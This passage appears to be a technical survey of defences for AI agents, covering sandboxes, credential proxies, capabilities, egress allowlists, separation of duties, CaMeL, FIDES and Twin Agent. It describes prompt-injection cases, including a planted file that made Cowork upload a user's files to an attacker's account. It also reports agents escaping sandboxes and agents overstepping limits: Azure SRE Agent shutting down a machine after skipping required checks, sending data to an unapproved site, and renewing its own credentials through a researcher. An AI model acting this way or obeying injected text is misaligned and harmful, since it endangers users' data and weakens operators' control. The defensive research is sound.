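These designs protect the host from the agent, but a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't divide it into compartments, so several of its tools may still share the same authority. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found access checks that applied to one tool but not to the agent's others, and subagents that inherited all their parent's permissions.

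*IsolateGPT*, a 2024 paper by Wu, Roesner and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes a system that separates the third-party apps an assistant uses. Each app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and gives it the data it needs. Apps can't contact one another directly. If an email app needs a file from a cloud-drive app, it sends a request to the hub in a fixed format, and the hub asks the user before passing it on. Ordinary code handles these exchanges, so an injected instruction cannot make it skip a step.

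The IsolateGPT paper compared its design with VanillaGPT, a version without isolation, on 1,598 attacks that tried either to make one app misuse another or to steal data. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, while on IsolateGPT 7.6% got as far as a permission request, always with a warning. An attack needed that permission to succeed, so at most 7.6% could have succeeded even if the user approved every request. In those cases the outcome still depends on the user, and people often approve such requests. IsolateGPT aims to stop attacks from spreading to other apps, but it does not stop a malicious email from taking over the email app itself.

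Both systems completed the test tasks about equally well. Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of the queries, but 42 of the 103 queries used no app, so that share would be lower for a heavy user of apps. Queries that used several apps took 65.3 seconds on average with isolation and 30.3 without it. Additional planning by the models took most of the extra time, and a sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much with isolation. Faster and cheaper models should reduce the added time and expense in absolute terms, but every additional app will still need its own planning.

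### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A boundary only protects against what happens after it is in place. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before working in it, but earlier versions read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands for Claude Code to run automatically. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code before agreeing to trust the project.

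Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user consented. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) identifies two related flaws listed in the US government's vulnerability database. One allowed project code to run too early, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. The other could leak data, including keys to Anthropic's services, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

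Anthropic fixed the problem by delaying the reading and running of project settings until the user had accepted the trust prompt. Developers of similar agents should treat local settings files as untrusted input, because someone else may have written them.

### What isolation hides from defenders

Companies often install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to companies, their security teams found that the virtual machine confining the agent also prevented this software from monitoring what the agent did inside it. The software could detect only a single hypervisor process.

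Anthropic partly addresses this by letting administrators export event logs afterwards. The logs help an investigation but do not replace live monitoring, because an attacker may have finished before anyone reads them.

Monitoring at the boundary can recover some of the lost visibility. gVisor already handles every system call, so its monitoring feature can check for signs of a break-in from outside the confined program. Airlock's supervisor records every file and network operation it performs for the agent. Neither relies on the program it monitors, though Airlock's log does not capture everything the agent computed.

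### Whether the standard tools held

Anthropic concluded that the standard isolation tools in its products had worked, while the components it built around them had failed. Its incidents fit this conclusion, since Claude Code read settings too early and a proxy that Anthropic wrote for Cowork let data leave through an approved destination. A plausible explanation is that attackers and researchers have spent years looking for holes in hypervisors and system-call filters, while a new proxy may have had only a few reviewers.

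However, the conclusion covers one company's products up to May 2026, and standard tools have failed elsewhere. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four flaws in a widely used container runtime that could let code escape, and two in Firecracker, both published in 2026. They found none of this kind in gVisor during the same period. They also found no published flaws in the software behind another microVM product, but nobody had publicly tested it in depth, so this is weak evidence that it is secure. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases of agents escaping from containers and from virtual machines through bugs or faulty configuration.

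According to OpenAI, its agents got past the isolation in the July 2026 breach through a previously unknown flaw in an off-the-shelf package service that they could reach from the sandbox. The breach does not fit Anthropic's distinction between standard and custom components, because OpenAI had not written the service and the service was not an isolation tool. OpenAI then strengthened its defences, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported another failure that September.

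Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare designs on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to say how much safer one is than another. Designers still have good reason to choose a heavily tested isolation tool over a home-made one, provided somebody checks its settings and keeps it up to date. But any service that confined code can reach is effectively part of the boundary, whoever wrote it, and needs the same scrutiny.

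## Limiting credentials, tools and network access

A sandbox limits where an agent's code runs, but most agents also have authority over services outside the sandbox, which they can use to do harm without crossing any boundary. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes an example from Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft service that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to an earlier case in its memory and shut the machine down, without stealing a password or leaving its sandbox.

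To prevent this kind of harm, the designer has to limit the agent's authority itself, including which credentials it can use, what it can do with its tools and which network services it can reach.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority in similar ways long before agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

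Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the compiler's directory held other sensitive files. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

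Hardy's solution was capabilities. A capability is a transferable right to perform particular actions on a particular resource, so it both identifies the resource and grants the permission. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the company would give it another for the statistics file. The compiler would have no capability for the billing file, so nobody could direct it there. *25 Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the familiar example of the handle that an operating system returns when a program opens a file. The slides attribute the compiler's mistake to too much "ambient authority", meaning permissions that apply to everything a program does, whoever asked for it.

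### A capability for one refund

The support assistant's refund tool could fail the same way the compiler did. The mail compartment passes on an order number from a customer's message. If the tool can refund every order and accepts any number, a customer can trigger a refund of somebody else's purchase. The shop's access table limits refunds to the original card, so the customer would not profit, but the shop would still lose the money.

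With capabilities, an ordinary program would identify the customer, preferably through a logged-in account, since senders can forge email addresses. It would then look up that customer's orders and create a right such as "refund order 4417, at most £60, to the original card, once, within the next hour". The refund tool would accept this right instead of an order number. An attacker who controlled the model could still get an undeserved refund, but only on the attacker's own order.

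Anyone who obtains a transferable capability may be able to use it, so the harness should hold the capability and show the model only a label such as "current order". The capability should also expire when the job ends. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that withdraws each capability as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. Without such a rule, a support agent could still refund one customer's order while reading the next customer's mail.

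### Keeping secrets out of the agent's compartment

Few online services issue rights this narrow. Most accept keys or tokens that work for whoever presents them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent holding such a credential can both use it and reveal it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) says that if the credential enters the model's context, copies may end up in conversation histories, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. An audit described in *Caging the Agents* found keys in startup scripts, project folders and files that any user of the machine could read.

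A designer can keep credentials away from the agent in five steps:

1. Put the real credentials in a store outside the agent's compartment.
2. Give the agent a stand-in that is useless elsewhere. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), this is a named placeholder.
3. Send the agent's requests through a proxy outside the compartment, and have the proxy check each request against the policy.
4. If the policy permits the request, have the proxy substitute the real credential, forward the request and return only the response.
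5. Use short-lived credentials, and make it possible to revoke one session's access without affecting others.

Azure SRE Agent follows this pattern closely. Ordinary command-line tools still request credentials as usual, so Microsoft did not have to rewrite them, but they receive a stand-in credential. Each stand-in works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A stand-in issued for one code repository will not work for another on the same site. Microsoft adopted this design after an early test in which the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent started a new login, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens. Credentials are now issued and renewed outside the agent's virtual machine.

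A proxy can check only the requests that pass through it, and an agent with a second, built-in web tool might bypass it. *aiAuthZ* therefore keeps the secrets only on the proxy, so the second tool would have no credential to use. GitHub applies a similar principle in its automated workflows, where it wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets" (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026).

In Claude Cowork, the user's own credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's own credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) similarly proposes that when a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential instead of a copy of the laptop's key. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, although an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour.

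Kenney and colleagues ran 16 probes from inside a sandbox to test a credential store made by their own company, and all 16 gave the secure result. A request to GitHub succeeded, but code in the sandbox could not find the credential in its environment, in its own request or in twelve common file locations. Three outside services that echo back whatever they receive got no credential either. This small test checked whether the product worked as designed and left out several harder cases, including a permitted destination that an attacker had taken over. A connection to an economic data service failed because the store put the key in the wrong part of the request.

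The same researchers used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the store, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The store hides a key without reducing what the key permits. If the shop's payment key can send money to any account, an agent that never sees the key can still do so through the proxy.

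Secrets can also reach an agent as ordinary data. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent found a password in a customer's code. It repeated the password in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Mehta and Agarwal report that Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognized secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

### Whose identity the agent should use

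The proxy must identify whose authority each request is made under. An agent can act as its user and inherit the user's permissions, or it can have its own account. Anthropic treats the choice as an open question and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* argues that agents "must never have the same identity as the user". With separate accounts, an administrator can give the agent fewer permissions than the person, revoke the agent's access without affecting the person's, and see in the logs which of them acted. The argument is persuasive because employees often have more access than they need, and an agent using the same identity would inherit all of it.

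But a separate account can turn the agent into a confused deputy. Suppose a company's shared agent can restart any server. A junior employee who lacks that permission could ask the agent to do it. Azure SRE Agent therefore follows the rule that an agent may narrow the caller's authority but never widen it. The system should allow an action only if the user may perform it, the agent may perform it and the task requires it. The junior employee's request would then fail because the employee isn't allowed to restart servers, even though the agent is.

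The rule is harder to apply when an alarm or a schedule starts the agent and no user is present, because someone must decide in advance whose permissions count as *U*.

Some designs combine the two identities. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent at the lower of two permission levels reads with its own identity and asks for temporary permission to act on the user's behalf when it needs to change something. *Agent Authenticator* uses an existing login method, token exchange, to identify both the agent and the user it is acting for, so the receiving service can record them.

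In the support assistant, the refund agent's permissions should also depend on both the customer and the shop. A customer has no authority to issue refunds, and the agent should not be free to choose which order to refund. The customer's identity should determine which order the agent can refund, and the shop's policy should determine how much.

### An approved address can still leak data

Network rules also limit an agent's authority. The usual method is an allowlist, which blocks traffic leaving a compartment (egress) unless it is going to an approved address. This prevents some leaks even when no attacker is involved. Azure SRE Agent once needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition site. The image was only a test, but a customer's data could have leaked the same way. Microsoft now blocks all destinations it has not approved.

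Such a rule would also have helped in Anthropic's internal exercise in February 2026, in which Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that placed the harmful request among routine set-up steps. All the runs used this prompt, so the figure measures how reliably it worked, not how often Claude would obey harmful prompts in general.

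Anthropic's protections inside the model judge an action partly by what the user wants, so they did little to prevent the theft. Blocking the outside address would have stopped it whatever the user appeared to want. The prompt was still a risk afterwards. When employees discussed it on Slack, someone noticed that internal agents read messages there and added a marker to show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

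An allowlist failed to stop an attack that an outside party reported to Anthropic. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list. An attacker could place a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked the address but not the account.

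Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as granting a capability. Approving an address lets an agent use every function available there, for any account, unless another check restricts it. A payment service that handles a shop's refunds might also offer payouts to new accounts and downloads of past transactions at the same address. A safer rule also specifies the account and the operation.

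| What the rule checks | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|
| Address | Use any function, with any account |
| Address and account | Use any function within the approved account |
| Address, account and operation | Misuse the approved operation, for example by writing private data into a permitted comment |

Anthropic's fix ties each request to the session it came from. A proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make the servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from other customer requests. However, an attacker who gained full control of the machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

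### Separating proposals from actions

Some designs check each action just before it happens, because even a request to the right account can be harmful. Accountants have long used separation of duties, under which no one person can both propose and approve a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Qishuai Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents that run commands and change files on a Windows computer.

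The design has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent cannot alter the gate, the policy or the log.

Agents can submit structured requests, which name an operation from a fixed list, give the full file path and put every other detail in a set format. The gate can then allow or refuse them without interpreting a command line, where the same deletion can take many forms. Lists of forbidden commands don't handle this variety well. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were easy to get around, depending on the kind of evasion.

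Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run. The gate records a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the executor recalculates it before running the file. Each approval also works only once. Jing added both rules after tests showed they were needed. An early version approved the description of an action but not the file itself, and in two of seven tests it ran a file that had changed after approval, which deleted a decoy. After the repair, none of the seven attempts ran.

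Jing tested the design on 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. The main results cover the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Four roles, structured requests and approvals tied to exact bytes | 30.8% |
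| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox accounts for the last large improvement, and Jing estimated its effect with a model instead of running every attack. In a partial check against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) took effect, which is close to the estimate, but they were not the attacks the model had predicted. The sandbox reliably blocked writes outside the project folder but did not reliably block deletions there, and in one case it let the agent delete a decoy file elsewhere on the computer.

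The full system wrongly blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed changes in fewer folders. A designer could avoid such conflicts by generating both sets of limits from one policy.

For comparison, Jing told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to seek approval before dangerous actions. The paper counted 94.7% of the disguised attacks as successful. This figure overstates how badly the models did, because the paper treated every request for approval as granted. It shows what happens when an agent can approve its own requests, but is weak evidence about a model working with an attentive person.

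In a test where eight processes wrote to the auditor's log at once, 31% of the records disappeared. A lock that let only one process write at a time stopped the losses.

### Following requests between agents and to websites

Jing's gate checks the proposed action without tracing the information that led to it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that also traces that information. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what is permitted and individual programs cannot override it.

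SEAgent gives each tool, agent and database labels describing how trustworthy or sensitive it is. During a task, it records how information passes between them, and before a tool runs, it checks the recorded path against its policies. If a browsing agent from an unverified publisher asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door, a check on the lock agent alone would allow it, because that agent has permission to open the door. SEAgent blocks the request because it began with an unverified agent. Ji and colleagues showed this protection against confused-deputy attacks only in case studies, since they had no large benchmark for such attacks.

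On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT and none against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, SEAgent again stopped every attack, but 43% to 55% succeeded against IsolateGPT when the malicious text came from a document database that its central hub read. These results are an exception to Rashidi's finding that researchers do not compare isolation with access control on the same tests.

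The perfect scores depend on accurate labels and suitable policies, and SEAgent allows any action that no policy covers. It raised two false alarms, both after an agent read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would stop the false alarms, but it would also mean trusting a site that almost anyone can edit.

Agents that operate a web browser are harder to control this way because their tools are general. A click may open an email on one page and delete it on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the website, since changes to a user's account generally have to be made through those requests.

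ceLLMate requires a website's developers to publish a list explaining what the site's important requests do, such as placing an order. They or another trusted party also write ready-made policies. A model that receives no text from web pages selects the policies that fit the user's task, and the user confirms the choice. The permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them. A policy can limit the number of actions as well as their size, because an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise place two $49 orders.

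Three models from 2025 chose the right policies for at least 94% of the test tasks. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in details such as a price limit, getting everything right in 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks. Users would therefore need to check the limits they confirm.

To test ceLLMate's enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that imitated a fully compromised agent on GitLab. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks and made page loading 7.25% to 15% slower. Every attack required an action that the policy prohibited, so the test confirmed that the checks worked when the policy was right. ceLLMate would not stop an agent from posting private information in a comment it was allowed to write, and it does not inspect WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates.

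### Azure SRE Agent in daily use

Azure SRE Agent combines several of these limits. The user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials the agent receives for the session. The agent can read information without approval, but a person must approve changes, and the system blocks deletions. Mehta and Agarwal acknowledge that this policy treats every change alike, whether the agent is restarting a spare test machine or an essential server.

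Microsoft also found and closed two gaps while running the service. An agent could sometimes perform a blocked action by using a different tool, and an outside tool server could expand its functions after Microsoft had approved it. Microsoft has not published attack success rates, so its account is less useful for estimating how often such systems fail than for learning how they fail.

| Design | What it checks | Main evidence | What can still go wrong |
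|---|---|---|---|
| Jing's four roles | Each action and the exact file it will run | 313 cases, with the sandbox's effect partly estimated | The policy may allow a harmful action |
| SEAgent | The path that information took before a tool call | No successful attacks on two benchmarks | No policy may cover the action |
| ceLLMate | Requests from the browser to a website | 12 of 12 scripted attacks blocked | A permitted request may carry harmful content |
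| Azure SRE Agent | The caller's role, the destination and the operation | A year in production, without published attack rates | A person may approve the wrong change |

An agent can also exceed its task while staying within its permissions. Rashidi describes a study in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated the limits of the task. When the researchers removed that statement, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs. A permission system would not stop these actions if the agent had permission for each one.

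Microsoft is building a separate guard to address part of this problem. The guard will assess the operation, its target and whether the evidence for the action is current, then either allow the action or refer it to a person. It could have stopped the premature shutdown of the virtual machine, because two of the five required checks were missing.

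## Passing data between compartments without passing instructions

Limits on credentials, tools and network access determine what each compartment can do, but compartments must also exchange data to be useful. The support assistant's mail compartment has to send the others data that identifies the order a customer is writing about. If a language model receives that data, it may treat any text in it as an instruction, so an attack can spread between compartments over the same connection.

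### Unchecked data in ordinary software

Conventional software has a version of this problem. An attacker who has taken over one compartment usually can't access another's memory directly, but can still send it malformed data through a permitted channel. If the receiving compartment uses the data without checking it, the separation may fail.

*Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) gives the example of FFmpeg, a video program, with its decoding library confined to a separate compartment. FFmpeg gets the memory address of a piece of text from the library, then reads from that address without checking it. A compromised library can return an empty address and crash FFmpeg. To prevent this kind of attack, FFmpeg has to confirm that the address points to readable memory and that the text there ends properly. Testing only for an empty address would not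 be enough, because the library could return some other invalid one. An earlier study used an automated testing tool to find 629 flaws of this general kind.

FFmpeg's programmers can define what counts as a valid memory address, but nobody can write an equivalent check for English, because the same words, such as "please refund order 4417", may be an honest request or part of an attack. A designer can instead keep untrusted text away from any model that can act, or restrict what crosses the boundary to data that ordinary code can check.

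### One model with tools, another with the text

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models and handles the data.

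Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1, and the controller puts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model. The controller stores the resulting summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user when the privileged model sends a command to display it. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary.

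Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is one of them and then pass it to the privileged model. The support assistant's form works the same way, since the mail compartment must choose a request type from a short list.

This pattern stops a malicious email from adding tool calls, because the model that chooses them never reads the email. But the quarantined model can still return false answers. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example found by researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to look up the address and send the document. The quarantined model does the lookup, and an instruction hidden in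 the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the plan unchanged and sends the document to the attacker. Checking the format doesn't help, since the attacker's address is a valid email address.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

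### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

The DeepMind researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, proposed a remedy called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL keeps the two models and also records where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It does this before any untrusted text arrives.
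2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values also depends on their sources.
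5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call, and the system can ask the user about doubtful cases.

CaMeL's designers call these labels "capabilities", although they describe data and are not rights to act like the capabilities in the previous section.

Suppose the shop rebuilt its support assistant this way, with a standing request to refund the order a customer complains about and to email the details. The privileged model might write this plan:

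```
message = next_message()
order = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", message, OrderNumber)
address = ask_reader("Where should we reply?", message, EmailAddress)
refund(order)
send_email(address, order_details(order))
```

An attacker logs in as a customer and sends a complaint about a kettle. The message contains hidden instructions to export the customer list, refund a stranger's order and send that order's details to an outside address.

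| Step | What the attacker wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message | An export of the customer list | The plan has no export step, and the quarantined model has no tools |
| Extract the order number | The stranger's order number | The quarantined model may return it, and the interpreter labels it as coming from the message |
| Extract the address | The outside address | The quarantined model may return it, and it passes the format check |
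| Make the refund | A refund of the stranger's order | The policy denies it because the order belongs to somebody else |
| Send the email | The stranger's order details | The policy denies it because the recipient may not read those details |

The refund policy would stop the plan before it sent any email. If the shop had left out that policy, the email policy would still keep the stranger's details private. Without either policy, the two models would refund the stranger's order and send out the details. Even with both policies, an attacker who gave a genuine order number could get an undeserved refund for that order, which is also the worst outcome in the three-compartment design.

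*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark with Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older Google model. Without a defense, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks.

This comparison probably understates CaMeL's completion rate. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues let the privileged model try a plan three times instead of ten, and they put the original result at about 35%. Tallam and Miller (2025) quote 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The rate evidently varies a lot with the set-up, so designers should measure it with the model they intend to use.

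### Combining labels

CaMeL applies an older method called information-flow control, which tracks data through a system and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for agents and introduces a system called FIDES. In FIDES, data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read the data.

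When a system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Costa and colleagues then define two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision and its details depend only on trusted data. It may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an attacker can gain from prompt injection but does not prevent it.

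### Why labels accumulate until work stops

An ordinary agent keeps everything it reads in one conversation. Once it reads one untrusted email, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and so does everything the model writes afterwards, because the system cannot reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced the output. The shop's assistant could no longer issue refunds after reading a customer's message. Combining data can only make labels stricter, so the agent is allowed to do less the longer it works.

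FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data in named variables, as in Willison's pattern, but only when reading the data would make the conversation's label stricter. If the date of a bank transaction is trusted and its description is not, the planning model receives the date and a variable name in place of the description. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both use the two-model pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

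Policies can also treat the parts of an action differently. For example, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in its body.

Sometimes the planning model must learn something from untrusted text before it can continue. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. FIDES can ask the quarantined model whether the emails request a meeting and restrict its answer to yes or no. The answer carries only one bit, which is very unlikely to hold a working injection, so a policy can let the planning model read it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, and the planning model passes the variable to the calendar without seeing its contents.

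Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
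| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding data in variables let FIDES complete some tasks that they would otherwise have blocked. With policies on, FIDES's task completion rate averaged about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's. The gap rose to 16 points with o1, a stronger model that handled the variables better. FIDES did worse only on travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and so barely hindered the ordinary agent.

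As with SEAgent, the perfect security score depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator does not know where attacks will come from.

### Twin Agent and very short hints

Planning in advance works poorly for long investigations. An agent fixing a software bug has to read files, run tests and revise its theory, so it can't write the whole plan before it starts. Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for this kind of work. An exploring agent reads the untrusted text but cannot take privileged actions, and a separate safe agent, which never sees that text, takes those actions. At each step, the exploring agent looks at what the safe agent has done so far and can send it a short hint about what to do next.

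Let *T* be the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *I* the safe agent's history. The exploring agent produces a hint *H*, and the safe agent chooses an action *A*:

*H* = explore(*T*, *U*, *I*)

*A* = act(*T*, *H*, *I*)

Untrusted data can affect the action only through the hint, *H*. The hint can be short because the exploring agent has access to the safe agent's information and has to supply only what is missing. The limit was 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 on the other tests. In the bug-fixing version, another check screens each hint for signs of injection, and the safe agent is instructed not to treat hints as commands.

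Unlike CaMeL, Twin Agent lets free text reach the model that has access to the tools. Its security depends on the assumption that recent models are hard to mislead with a very short text, especially one that must also pass the screening.

The bug-fixing test used 232 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, with malicious instructions added to the bug reports. DecodingTrust-Agent supplied 60 tasks in finance and customer management.

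| Test and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

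Twin Agent kept nearly all the usefulness of the undefended agents, although the AgentDojo average includes a fall from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks. Each bug-fixing task cost about twice as much as it did without the defense.

Because these attacks were not designed to defeat Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues built one that was, and it took complete control of the exploring agent. Malicious hints got past the screening in 57 of the 232 bug-fixing tasks, and the safe agent carried out the harmful action in 11 (4.7% of the total). When they repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the 55 runs ended in harm, so they concluded that the failures were largely random. However, an attacker who can submit many bug reports gets many chances. The researchers also say that the design offers no formal guarantee.

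In small tests, longer hints led to more completed tasks but also more successful attacks, so a designer can use the length limit to balance usefulness against security. The right limit may depend on whether the safe agent can check the hints it receives. A coding agent can compare a hint about a bug with the code, but the shop's assistant has little evidence for checking a claim that a kettle arrived broken.

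### What it means for an agent to be secure

A benchmark can show that certain attacks failed, but not that every attack will fail. To prove more, researchers need a definition of security. Noninterference, a classical definition, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on secret data. This is too strict for many useful agents. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, even if the person asking is an attacker.

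*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor checking its actions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if prompt injection lets an attacker tell secrets apart only when the attacker could also tell them apart using the reference agent.

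Dongol defines a leak by comparing two runs in which the attacker sends the same messages but the secrets differ. If the attacker observes different results, the agent has leaked the difference between those secrets. Leaving aside some conditions on how the runs start, the definition says that for every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂:

if the real agent can leak the difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂, so can the reference agent.

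The attacker may send the reference agent a different message. An injection that makes the calendar assistant reveal a password-reset code counts as a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code. Revealing the user's free hours doesn't, since an ordinary meeting request would have revealed them too.

Dongol used proof-checking software to prove or refute relative security for 25 small example agents. In one example, a quarantined model drafts a reply after reading the user's private notes and an attacker's email, and the plan sends the reply to the attacker. Without labels, the agent can leak the notes, because an injection can make the model quote them. With CaMeL-style labels, the reply is marked as derived from private notes and the monitor blocks it, so the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves.

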